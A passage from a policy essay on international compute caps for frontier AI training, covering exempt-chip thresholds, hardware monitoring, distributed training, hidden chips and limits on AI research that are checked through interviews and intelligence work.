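Nobody knows D, but if it were 10^27 FLOP, the sixteen exempt chips would be enough after just under eight years at 3× a year, a little under five at 6×, and about three at 16×. Reducing the exemption to one chip would add two and a half years at 3× but only one at 16×, and inspectors would have far more places to check. Scher and Thiergart conclude more generally that monitoring has to expand over time or cover a great deal of hardware from the beginning.

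The formula is probably optimistic. Several small groups could share one training run over the internet, and Barnett expects small clusters to become more dangerous as methods for doing this improve. Some owners would also hide chips. Another discovery like the transformer would bring the date forward.

At that point no revision of the cap helps, because the training it is meant to prevent takes place outside the scheme. Scher and colleagues doubt that a government could monitor ordinary consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their restrictions on research are meant to stop technology from reaching that point. They think these restrictions are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction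 of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also thinks it could fail if researchers moved to a country that doesn't cooperate, or if governments refused to open their classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems learn to do the research, restrictions aimed at human researchers would achieve much less.
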